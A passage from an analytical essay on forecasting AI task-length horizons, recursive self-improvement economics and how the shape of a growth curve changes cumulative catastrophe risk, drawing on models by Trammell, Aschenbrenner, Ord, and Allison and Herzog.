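With the limit, the curve never reaches infinity, but it reaches the one-year horizon only a month later, because only three of the seven doublings needed come after the limit applies. Reaching the 125-year horizon takes ten doublings after the limit applies, so the delay grows to ten months. If the minimum doubling time were two months instead of three, that delay would be two months. In month 50, when the unlimited curve reaches infinity, the curve with a three-month limit is at about a million hours, or 500 working years.

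The ceiling matters a lot if Lifland is right that an automated coder needs a 125-year horizon, but it makes no difference if one month of work is enough, because both curves reach that horizon in about 12 months.

The time that experiments and training runs take could limit how fast doublings come. If three months of each four-month doubling are spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast programmers could not shorten a doubling to less than three months. The limit also depends on how many doublings each training run produces. Three-month runs allow four doublings a year if each run produces one, and eight if each produces two.

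A shortage of computing for experiments would have a similar effect, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company cannot run all the experiments its programmers could prepare. More chips, or experiments that need less computing, would raise this limit.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes a limit that more chips may not remove, which is how much research can be done in parallel. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by making more of the same goods, but doubling a research effort may not double its discoveries, because a second team that discovers the same thing as the first adds almost nothing. A million AI researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results,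 and some discoveries can only be made after others.

### When AI research feeds itself

Even if long tasks bring no special advantage, doublings could speed up because AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would continue without more computing or more human researchers. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which research improves them, and C the capability of the resulting AI. Growth in A keeps accelerating if

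ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. Studies of software and AI estimate it to be below one, because ideas get harder to find. The product describes the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the first term is 0.4, the product has to exceed 0.6 for the sum to exceed one.

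When the sum is below one, growth from feedback alone dwindles, but feedback still speeds up progress while other inputs are growing. Suppose computing and hiring raise research output at a rate g. In this model, with constant elasticities, A then settles at a growth rate of g / (1 − ε), where ε is the sum. If ε rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the long-run growth rate doubles and then stays constant. AI could therefore double a company's rate of progress while the company is still far from an infinite horizon.

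Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents launched is 9% per point. If these gains compound over a year's progress of 14 points, research would become a little over three times as productive, compared with the factor of about seven needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

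The 9% is based on AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it may be too high. A METR study cited in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* found that people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance sped up their work. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

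The AI Futures Project's model also falls short of the threshold in its central case. After AI has automated all AI research, improvement can still come from better judgment about which experiments to run. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed from this source alone takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

But feedback can bring powerful AI within a decade without being self-sustaining. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa leaves out d because he considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine it. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model starts with 25% to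 50% of tasks automated in January 2026 and reaches 99% in 2032 in the median case, even though growth in computing slows after 2029.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours with parameters he calls educated guesses, and it can't be tested on past data because there was too little automation before 2025. He assumes that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure of efficiency, the computing needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That measure leaves out gains that appear only in larger models or in practical use, so the true rate could be higher.

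### Is the feedback compounding in 2026?

The most direct evidence that the acceleration might be self-sustaining is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed within a year. But that increase also fits feedback that is raising growth to a new constant rate. To tell these apart, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising when computing power and staff do not.

Two indices gave different results for one model in spring 2026, which leaves the same doubt. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version, the model appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd found no clear explanation of how the two indices differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming tasks and Epoch AI's depends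 more on mathematics. He gives Anthropic's more weight because programming matters more for starting the feedback. The faster result still comes from only one model on a company's own index.

If Todd's guess is right, the result fits a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI gets rapidly better at the narrow task of optimising AI systems but not at most other work. Acceleration could then appear in coding benchmarks well before it affected the wider economy. The acceleration could also stall if AI became very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not at others that research needs.

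In Naam's four-month record, growth on OpenAI's own research tasks is slow and shows no sign of compounding. These tasks are closer than public coding tests to the work that would have to speed up for growth to compound.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* starts from the 12-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 can do and forecasts that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks lasting days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. This forecast does not depend on faster doublings either. A constant doubling time of four months gives 68 hours by December 2026 and about 540 hours, or 14 working weeks, a year later.

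AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

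## How each curve changes the date a threshold is reached

Whether AI ever reaches a threshold depends on how much growth is still to come. Let r(t) be the doubling rate at time t, H₀ the time horizon today and H\* the threshold. Adding up the doubling rate over a period gives the number of doublings in it, so AI reaches the threshold only if

∫₀^∞ r(t) dt > log₂(H\* / H₀)

The left side is the number of doublings over all future time, and the right side is the number needed to reach the threshold. The threshold date is when the running total of doublings equals the right side.

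Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up the same growth by level instead of by date. If capability grows at a speed f(H) when it stands at level H, a small gain dH takes a time of dH/f(H), and the time to reach the threshold is

T = ∫ dH / f(H), from H₀ to H\*

This works only if f stays above zero all the way to the threshold. A ceiling on the level is a point where f falls to zero.

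### A work-month and a work-year

This section's example is an illustration, not a forecast. The time horizon is 16 hours in month 0, and each doubling takes four months unless something slows it. The two thresholds are 167 hours, a month of human work, and 2,000 hours, about a year. They are 3.38 and 6.97 doublings away.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued in an earlier essay that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, so such an AI might be able to learn how an organisation works. The researchers could not rule out that an AI with this ability would be capable of catastrophic harm.

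In the formulas below, n is the number of doublings needed and L is the ceiling. The last row uses the 8% shortening from the earlier example of accelerating growth.

| Curve | Months needed | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4n | Month 13.5 | Month 27.9 |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer | 4 · (1.15ⁿ − 1) / 0.15 | Month 16.1 | Month 43.9 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 4n + 4 · log₂((L − H₀) / (L − H\*)) | Month 14.5 | Never |
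| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | Same formula | Month 23.5 | Never |
| Each doubling takes 8% less time | 4 · (1 − 0.92ⁿ) / 0.08 | Month 12.3 | Month 22.0 |

The logistic curves double every four months when they are far below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 200 hours, growth in month 0 is already 8% slower than that.

The "never" entries follow from the crossing rule. A horizon of 16 hours can double only 5.97 times before it reaches 1,000 hours, which is enough to reach the work-month threshold but not the work-year. With a ceiling of 200 hours, it can double 3.64 times, barely more than the 3.38 doublings needed for the work-month.

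Which curve arrives first also depends on the threshold. The curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling reaches the work-month seven weeks before the curve whose doubling times lengthen by 15%, but never reaches the work-year. Someone who believes in a ceiling may therefore have to prepare for a danger that arises at a lower threshold sooner than someone who expects growth to slow but never stop.

### How a ceiling delays the thresholds below it

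The logistic formula is the constant-growth formula plus a term for the delay the ceiling causes. This delay is small when the threshold is far below the ceiling and grows without limit as the threshold approaches the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Date of the 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | Month 13.6 |
| 1,000 hours | Month 14.5 |
| 500 hours | Month 15.7 |
| 200 hours | Month 23.5 |
| 170 hours | Month 36.3 |
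| 167 hours or less | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 10,000 hours to 500 delays reaching the work-month threshold by only two months, while lowering it from 200 hours to 170 delays it by almost 13 months. If a threshold is far below any plausible ceiling, a forecaster can ignore the ceiling and concentrate on the growth rate.

The delay also depends on how abruptly the curve bends. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, by an amount proportional to the level. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe another S-curve that is exactly exponential up to half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. With a ceiling of 200 hours, that curve would reach the work-month soon after month 15, compared with month 23.5 for the logistic curve. With any ceiling of 334 hours or more, it would get there in month 13.5, the same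 as with no ceiling.

### Slowing growth as a power law

Growth that slows without a ceiling delays every threshold. In the example, making each doubling take 15% longer than the one before delays the work-month by less than three months and the work-year by 16 months. For the 125 years of work that Lifland thinks an automated coder needs, the delay is almost nine years. Longer horizons are delayed more because they require more doublings, each slower than the last. The computing slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues model also delays the longest horizons most.

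A fixed lengthening of this kind makes the horizon grow as a power of time. With a first doubling of length τ and each later one q times as long as the last, the earlier formula for n doublings becomes

t = τ · (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1)

Rearranging gives qⁿ = 1 + t/a, where a = τ/(q − 1). The horizon after n doublings is H₀ · 2ⁿ. Since 2 can be written as q^k, with k = log 2 / log q, this equals H₀ · (qⁿ)^k, which gives the earlier formula for slowing growth:

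H = H₀ · (1 + t/a)^k

For q = 1.15 and τ = 4 months, a is 26.7 months and k is 4.96, so the horizon eventually grows almost as the fifth power of time. The horizon has no ceiling, because any positive power of time grows without limit.

The same curve comes out of a standard model of diminishing returns, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the level raised to a power p:

dH/dt = c · H^p

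When p is 1, growth is exponential. Ord shows that when p is below 1, the level grows roughly as t^(1/(1 − p)), and each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. In the example, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so p is about 0.8. In Erdil's forecast, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last, so p is just below 0.5 and the level grows roughly as the square of time. Even if each doubling took four times as long as the last, the level would still grow as the square root of time and eventually pass every threshold.

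Ord warns that the absence of a ceiling results from using a power law. A power law makes returns diminish by the same proportion at every level, so they never run out, but a slightly more flexible equation can easily produce a ceiling. An estimate that returns are diminishing therefore does not show whether they will reach zero.

A variant of the example shows how hard the two cases are to tell apart. On the 15% curve, the doubling rate takes 27 months to halve, then another 53 months to halve again, then 107. Because each halving takes twice as long as the last, the number of doublings has no limit. If the doubling rate instead starts at the same value and falls equally fast at first, but keeps halving every 18.5 months, there are only 7.15 doublings in total, which puts a ceiling at about 2,280 hours. This second curve is a Gompertz curve, another S-curve that forecasters commonly use.

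| | 15% longer each time | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after 12 months | 101 hours | 97 hours |
| Reaches 167 hours | Month 16.1 | Month 17.1 |
| Reaches 2,000 hours | Month 43.9 | Month 97 |
| Reaches 3,000 hours | Month 49.9 | Never |

No current test could distinguish 101 hours from 97. The two curves reach the work-month threshold within a month of each other, but they reach the work-year threshold more than four years apart.

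### What an uncertain ceiling does to a forecast

Forecasters rarely know where a ceiling is, because the early part of an S-curve shows little about where it will level off. For the abrupt S-curve that Sandberg and colleagues describe, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from below half the ceiling would fit every higher ceiling equally well.

Fitting an S-curve tends to give a ceiling that is too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) observes that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues add that forecasters typically place the inflection point close to the present. For example, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts announced an imminent peak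 while production kept rising.

A forecaster can instead assign probabilities to different ceilings. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a ceiling below 2,000 hours and a 70% chance of constant growth with no ceiling. Suppose also that the doubling time under constant growth follows a lognormal distribution with a median of four months and an 80% interval from 2.7 to six months. The table shows how the forecast for the work-year changes with the probability of a low ceiling.

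| Chance of a ceiling below 2,000 hours | Median date | Chance of a 2,000-hour horizon within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Month 28 | 79% |
| 10% | Month 29 | 71% |
| 30% | Month 33 | 55% |
| 49% | Month 54 | 40% |
| 51% | Never | 39% |

With a 30% chance that a ceiling keeps capability from ever reaching the threshold, the median date is month 33, only five months later than if a ceiling were impossible. Someone told only the median would not know about that 30% chance. There is no average date, because in some cases the threshold is never reached, and the 80% interval has no upper end.

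When the chance of a low ceiling is close to 50%, the median exaggerates small differences between forecasts. Raising that chance from 49% to 51% moves the median from four and a half years to "never", although the chance of a 2,000-hour horizon within three years barely changes. Two people who agree about almost everything could therefore publish medians that look irreconcilable. The chance of reaching the threshold by a given date does not have this problem, and is more useful to anyone who has to prepare by that date.

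The mixture leaves out ceilings just above the threshold, but these contribute little to the late dates if the forecaster has only a vague idea of where the ceiling is. To delay the 2,000-hour work-year by two years, a logistic ceiling would have to be less than 2% above that threshold, and such a forecaster would give little probability to so narrow a range. Slowing growth without a ceiling can produce late dates much more easily.

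Late dates can also come from ceilings that researchers later overcome. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Researchers could get past the limits of a particular technology by replacing it. If a ceiling below the threshold has a 10% chance of being overcome each year, half of such ceilings remain after six and a half years and 12% after 20. The 30% chance of "never" has by then fallen to less than 4%, and the rest has become a chance of reaching the threshold late.

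Published forecasts have long tails. In an essay for Forethought, Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that most people would take a forecast of "four years" to mean between three and five, whereas Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance to one year or less and another 10% to more than 25. Ord therefore recommends planning for the whole range.

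### Higher reliability and other kinds of task

All the dates so far are for a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% have been four to six times shorter and have doubled at about the same rate. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, AI reaches each threshold at an 80% success rate 2.3 doublings after reaching it at 50%.

| Curve | 167 hours at 80% | 2,000 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|
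| Constant | Month 22.8 | Month 37.1 |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer | Month 32.5 | Month 71.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Month 33.1 | Never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | Never | Never |
| Each doubling takes 8% less time | Month 18.9 | Month 27.0 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays both thresholds by nine months if growth is constant. If each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, it delays the work-month by 16 months and the work-year by 27. If growth levels off, the higher standard lowers the ceiling on task length from 200 hours to 40, so the work-month is never reached. Disagreement about how reliable a dangerous system has to be can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the curve.

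In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Extending METR's fitted curve to 98% would give dates about six and a half doublings later than the 50% dates, or 26 months later at a constant pace. But nobody has tested the curve at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

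The capability that matters may also lie outside software. A harm that needs several kinds of skill becomes feasible only when AI is good enough at all of them. According to METR, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models see poorly. Under constant growth, if those horizons double at the same pace as software horizons, they reach a work-month 21 to 27 months later. With the 15% lengthening and the same 40- to 100-fold gap, the delay is about four to five and a half years.

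For long tasks, the threshold is poorly defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa says METR's tests don't settle whether a three-year horizon means an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely on its own. Ord compares the time horizon to the engineering measure "mean time between failures", which becomes infinite once a machine stops making mistakes. An AI could have an infinite horizon on METR's kind of task and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, so it could pass any horizon threshold without posing the danger forecasters had associated with that threshold.

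If growth is constant, a vague threshold makes the forecast date only slightly less precise. If the harm needs a 4,000-hour horizon instead of a 2,000-hour one, it comes four months later. With the 15% lengthening, it comes almost 11 months later, and with a ceiling of 3,000 hours it never comes.

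## Why slower growth can keep the window of vulnerability open longer

A growth curve that delays a danger also delays any protection that depends on further progress. If the protection needs a more capable AI than the harm does, slower growth can delay the protection by more than it delays the harm, which leaves people exposed for longer. The argument has three premises:

1. AI makes a harm feasible once it reaches a certain capability level.
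2. Adequate protection against that harm depends on AI reaching a higher level.
3. While capability lies between the two levels, every month carries some chance of catastrophe.

If all three are true, anything that lengthens the time AI spends between the lower level and the higher one raises the total risk. A slowdown that ends before AI reaches the lower level only delays that period.

### A harm at a work-month and protection at a work-year

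Suppose AI makes a catastrophic harm feasible at a time horizon of 167 hours and makes protection possible at 2,000. As before, the horizon is 16 hours in month 0 and doubles every four months unless something changes the pace. Suppose also that the hazard rate inside the window is 1% a month. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the total risk over T months is

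1 − e^(−hT)

| Curve | Window opens | Window closes | Length | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 8% less time | Month 12.3 | Month 22.0 | 9.7 months | 9% |
| Constant | Month 13.5 | Month 27.9 | 14.3 months | 13% |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer | Month 16.1 | Month 43.9 | 27.8 months | 24% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Month 14.5 | Never | No end | 70% after ten years in the window |

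The window lasts almost twice as long under slowing growth as under constant growth. By the time the horizon reaches 167 hours, a doubling takes 6.4 months instead of four, and the last doubling before 2,000 hours takes 9.2 months. The effect is stronger for dangers that arise at higher levels. If both thresholds were 12 times higher, the window would still last 14.3 months under constant growth, but 46 months under slowing growth.

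Forecasters may not be able to tell in advance how long the window will last. The Gompertz curve from the earlier comparison stays close to the slowing curve for the first year, but its window lasts 80 months and the total risk is 55%.

The 1% monthly hazard is an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested the same figure as a cap on the existential risk each leading AI company may cause per month. With a hazard of 0.1% a month, the risks under constant and slowing growth would be 1.4% and 2.7%, and ten years under the ceiling would carry a risk of 11%. The order of the curves stays the same, but other considerations could easily matter more at such a low hazard.

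### State risk and step risk

The argument covers only risk that accumulates with time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this state risk and distinguished it from step risk, which comes from making a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives nuclear war and asteroid strikes as examples of state risk, because the chance that one has happened grows with every year of waiting. Its example of step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, which could cause a sudden spike in danger no matter how long people had waited.

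Gan, an economist, studies a model that contains both. If F is the capability of the most advanced AI and Ḟ the speed at which it rises, the hazard rate is

λ = e^(−S) · ( h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ )

Here h(F) is the state hazard at level F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both down. The total risk is the hazard added up over time. If S is fixed and AI reaches the same final level, slower progress adds state risk because AI spends more time at each level. It leaves step risk unchanged, because halving the speed halves the step hazard at any moment but doubles how long it lasts.

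The size of this effect depends on how much of the risk is state risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, in which state risk makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If safety knowledge at each level stayed the same, the chance would rise to 87.5% if every level took twice as long to pass and fall to about 65% if every level took half as long. These figures are illustrative, because the scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments and nobody has measured the hazards. According to the paper, researchers would probably use extra months to learn how to make AI safer, which could outweigh the longer exposure.

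*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a similar model, notes that when capability stops rising, step risk ends but state risk continues at the level it had reached. In the worked example, a ceiling of 1,000 hours prevents the step risk of the last doubling before protection but leaves people exposed to the state risk indefinitely.

Some state risks are too small to support the argument. McAleese roughly estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower its step risk by one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to work on alignment. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay would add only 0.0001 percentage points. On his figures, state risk would have to be around 1% a year to cancel the benefit of the delay, and only human technology, including AI itself, could pose a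 risk that large.

### Adding up risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend the argument from one window to the whole future of technology. They ask how the pace of progress affects the chance that humanity ever goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and they rewrite it as a sum over technology levels:

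X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Ȧ is the speed of progress at capability level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent there per unit of capability. The probability of survival is e^(−X), where X is the risk per unit time at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Speed affects X only through the time spent at each level, so passing through any range of levels faster lowers the risk from that range and leaves the risk from other ranges unchanged.

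The numbers in the worked example come from the same sum. At a risk of 1% a month, each doubling inside the window adds 4% to cumulative risk under constant growth. Under slowing growth, the first doubling adds 6.4% and the last adds 9.2%.

An acceleration can look like a mistake to the people living through it, because it brings dangerous levels of capability sooner. Until month 30 of the example, the slower curve has accumulated less risk than constant growth, because its window opened later. After that, the slower curve becomes the more dangerous of the two, because under constant growth the window has already closed.

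Speed affects the chance of long-term survival only if X is finite. If the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough at higher levels, X is finite and faster progress reduces it. Otherwise X is infinite, and catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. X is always infinite if progress stops permanently at a level where the hazard is above zero. With the ceiling in the worked example, the risk is 70% after ten years in the window, 91% after 20, and gets ever closer to 100%.

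### How wealth could make later levels safer

Nothing in this calculation explains why higher levels of technology would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that someone relying on it alone would be speeding up progress in the blind hope that the hazard eventually falls. They therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard:

δ = c · A^α · x^β

A is the most that people could consume, x is the share of A they actually consume, and c, α and β are positive constants. If x stays the same, advancing technology always raises the hazard. But because β is larger than α, people could lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.

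At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly. As they get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve after a similar pattern once proposed for inequality. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each point on this curve, and the prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now.

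The hazard falls fast enough for survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough with wealth. The parameter γ measures how quickly it drops, and must exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take a value of 1.5 from the macroeconomic literature. With a hazard of 0.1% a year today and growth of 2% a year, their simulation gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that by only about 0.7 percentage points, because ten years at such a low hazard carry little risk. The hazard in the worked example is about 120 times as high, so a delay of little more than a year makes a large difference there.

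Growth without a ceiling can also be too slow in this model. If A grows as a power of time, tᵏ, survival is possible only when

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's values, k has to be greater than five for cumulative risk to be finite. Below that, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly. This threshold cannot be applied to time horizons, because A measures what an economy can consume.

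### The safest speed is above zero

For step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ describes how danger changes when several experiments run at once. Summed over technology levels, the risk depends on Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't matter. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, and faster progress adds risk. If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces risk.

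When all risk is step risk, complete stagnation is the safest choice, because people never run the later experiments at all. With some state risk as well, stagnation is no longer safe, and the two kinds of risk pull in opposite directions. Let v be the speed of progress, h the state hazard and c · v^ζ the step hazard. The risk per unit of progress is

h / v + c · v^(ζ−1)

When ζ = 2, cumulative risk is lowest at the growth speed where the state and step hazards are equal. Suppose that in the worked example both hazards are 1% a month when the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then adds 8% to cumulative risk, 4% from each hazard. If growth is twice as fast, state risk falls to 2% per doubling but step risk rises to 8%, for a total of 10%. If growth is half as fast, state risk rises to 8% and step risk falls to 2%, so the total is again 10%.

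The newer version of the paper, from December 2025, makes this its main result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, step risk can make this rate finite, but it stays above zero while any state risk exists. 2PM concludes that people should steer and reinforce rather than brake, which goes further than the result. A positive safest rate means that permanent stagnation isn't the safest option, but the present rate could be above or below the safest one.

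Safety policy can make faster growth safer even when ζ is above 1. In the 2024 version, once the planner has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration reduces step risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This result depends on safety measures that cost the same however many experiments they cover, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, and doesn't hold for equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is not a thorough study of step risk.

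### Hiding and detecting nuclear weapons programmes

A model of nuclear proliferation provides a published example of a window that opens under an S-curve and stays open. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compare the technology that helps a state build a nuclear weapon in secret with the technology that helps others find out. They give each an index. Concealment starts at 20 and follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 120:

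P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 · e^(−0.23t))

The ceiling represents physical limits, such as how much material a hidden plant can process. With a growth coefficient of 0.23 a year, concealment at first doubles about every three years. Detection starts at 50, then rises by five points in year 3 and four in year 7. It improves in jumps because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

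Concealment overtakes detection after 6.27 years, at 55 points. The upgrade in year 7 raises detection to 59, just short of concealment at 60, but by year 10 concealment is 21 points ahead. The S-curve's inflection point is also in year 7, so growth starts to slow just after the window opens. The window stays open despite the slowdown because the curve's ceiling is about twice as high as the last level of detection. A ceiling below 55 would have prevented the window from opening.

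To calculate the risk, Allison and Herzog assume that states begin a secret weapons programme at a rate of 5% a year worldwide. The chance of detecting one falls as concealment improves relative to detection, but never below 10%. The first crossing date in the table is theirs, and the other two follow from their formula.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | Expected undetected programmes in ten years |
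|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | Year 6.3 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 |

The model therefore supports only part of the window argument. In the model, a danger does not end when AI capability levels off above the level of the defence. But slower growth is safer in all three scenarios, because detection improves on a schedule that does not depend on AI capability, so faster growth opens the window earlier without closing it any sooner.

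Allison and Herzog also try a much larger detection programme, with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In the slowest scenario, it cuts the expected number of undetected programmes from 0.17 to 0.003. They conclude that detection stays ahead for the decade and list the date when concealment overtakes it as infinite. But by their formula, concealment passes the new detection level of 82 points in year 10.3, four months after the simulation ends. Without further upgrades, the larger detection programme delays the window by about four years rather than preventing it.

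Allison and Herzog stress that their model is a way of thinking about the problem. Its indices do not measure anything directly, and they chose several of the important values because those values seemed plausible. One is the extra temptation when concealment is far ahead, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. Including it changes nothing within ten years in the slowest scenario, but in the fastest it raises the expected number of undetected programmes from 0.40 to 1.44.

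### A safer level beyond the dangerous one

The window argument fails if no level of AI brings adequate protection. Suppose the hazard in the worked example doubles to 2% a month at 2,000 hours instead of disappearing. The table shows the total risk by month 60 in both cases.

| Curve | Protection at 2,000 hours | Hazard doubles at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 54% |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer | 24% | 45% |
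| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 37% | 37% |

A curve that levels off is the most dangerous if safety lies beyond its ceiling. If something worse lies there instead, the ranking of the curves reverses and this one becomes the least dangerous. Someone could therefore accept every calculation about the length of the window and still prefer slower growth.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models two hazards, one that rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption and one that rises towards an upper limit. In both cases, cumulative risk is infinite if consumption keeps growing, so a catastrophe is eventually certain and faster growth only makes it come sooner. Like the Kuznets curve's equation, these are assumptions about the hazard, and we don't yet have the data to choose between them.

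The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth would reduce the risk. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The newer model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism.

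This argument still relies on a planner who weighs safety against consumption correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failures could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. The problem is worse for AI, because competing companies and governments make the decisions and the window of vulnerability may last only months. If a society needs decades of rising wealth before it pays for safety, this mechanism would help it little in a 14-month window.

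### Attack and defence on different scales

The worked example uses one time horizon for both the harm and the protection, so a slowdown affects both. If they depend on different kinds of progress, the result depends on which kind slows.

| What slows by 15% per doubling | Window | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 13.5 to month 27.9 | 14.3 months |
| Only the capability behind the harm | Month 16.1 to month 27.9 | 11.7 months |
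| Only the capability behind the protection | Month 13.5 to month 43.9 | 30.4 months |
| Both | Month 16.1 to month 43.9 | 27.8 months |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result likewise applies only when everything that determines the hazard speeds up together. In their counterexample, protection improves over time regardless of the state of technology, and faster growth makes an otherwise survivable future unsurvivable.

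Placing attackers and defenders on a single scale is most plausible when both use the same AI for the same kind of work, as they may when searching software for flaws. It is less plausible for nuclear proliferation, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, while detection depends on governments paying for satellites and sensors.

Even on a single scale, people still have to build and install a protection after an AI becomes capable of designing it. If that takes another year, every window that closes lasts 12 months longer. The window under the slower curve is then about one and a half times as long as under constant growth (39.8 months against 26.3), instead of nearly twice as long. The larger the share of the window that people spend on building and installation, the less the growth of AI affects its length.

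### A peak too high to survive

A safer level only helps people who live to reach it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant objects that Aschenbrenner's argument assumes people are already well up the "risk mountain". If the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than climbing it.
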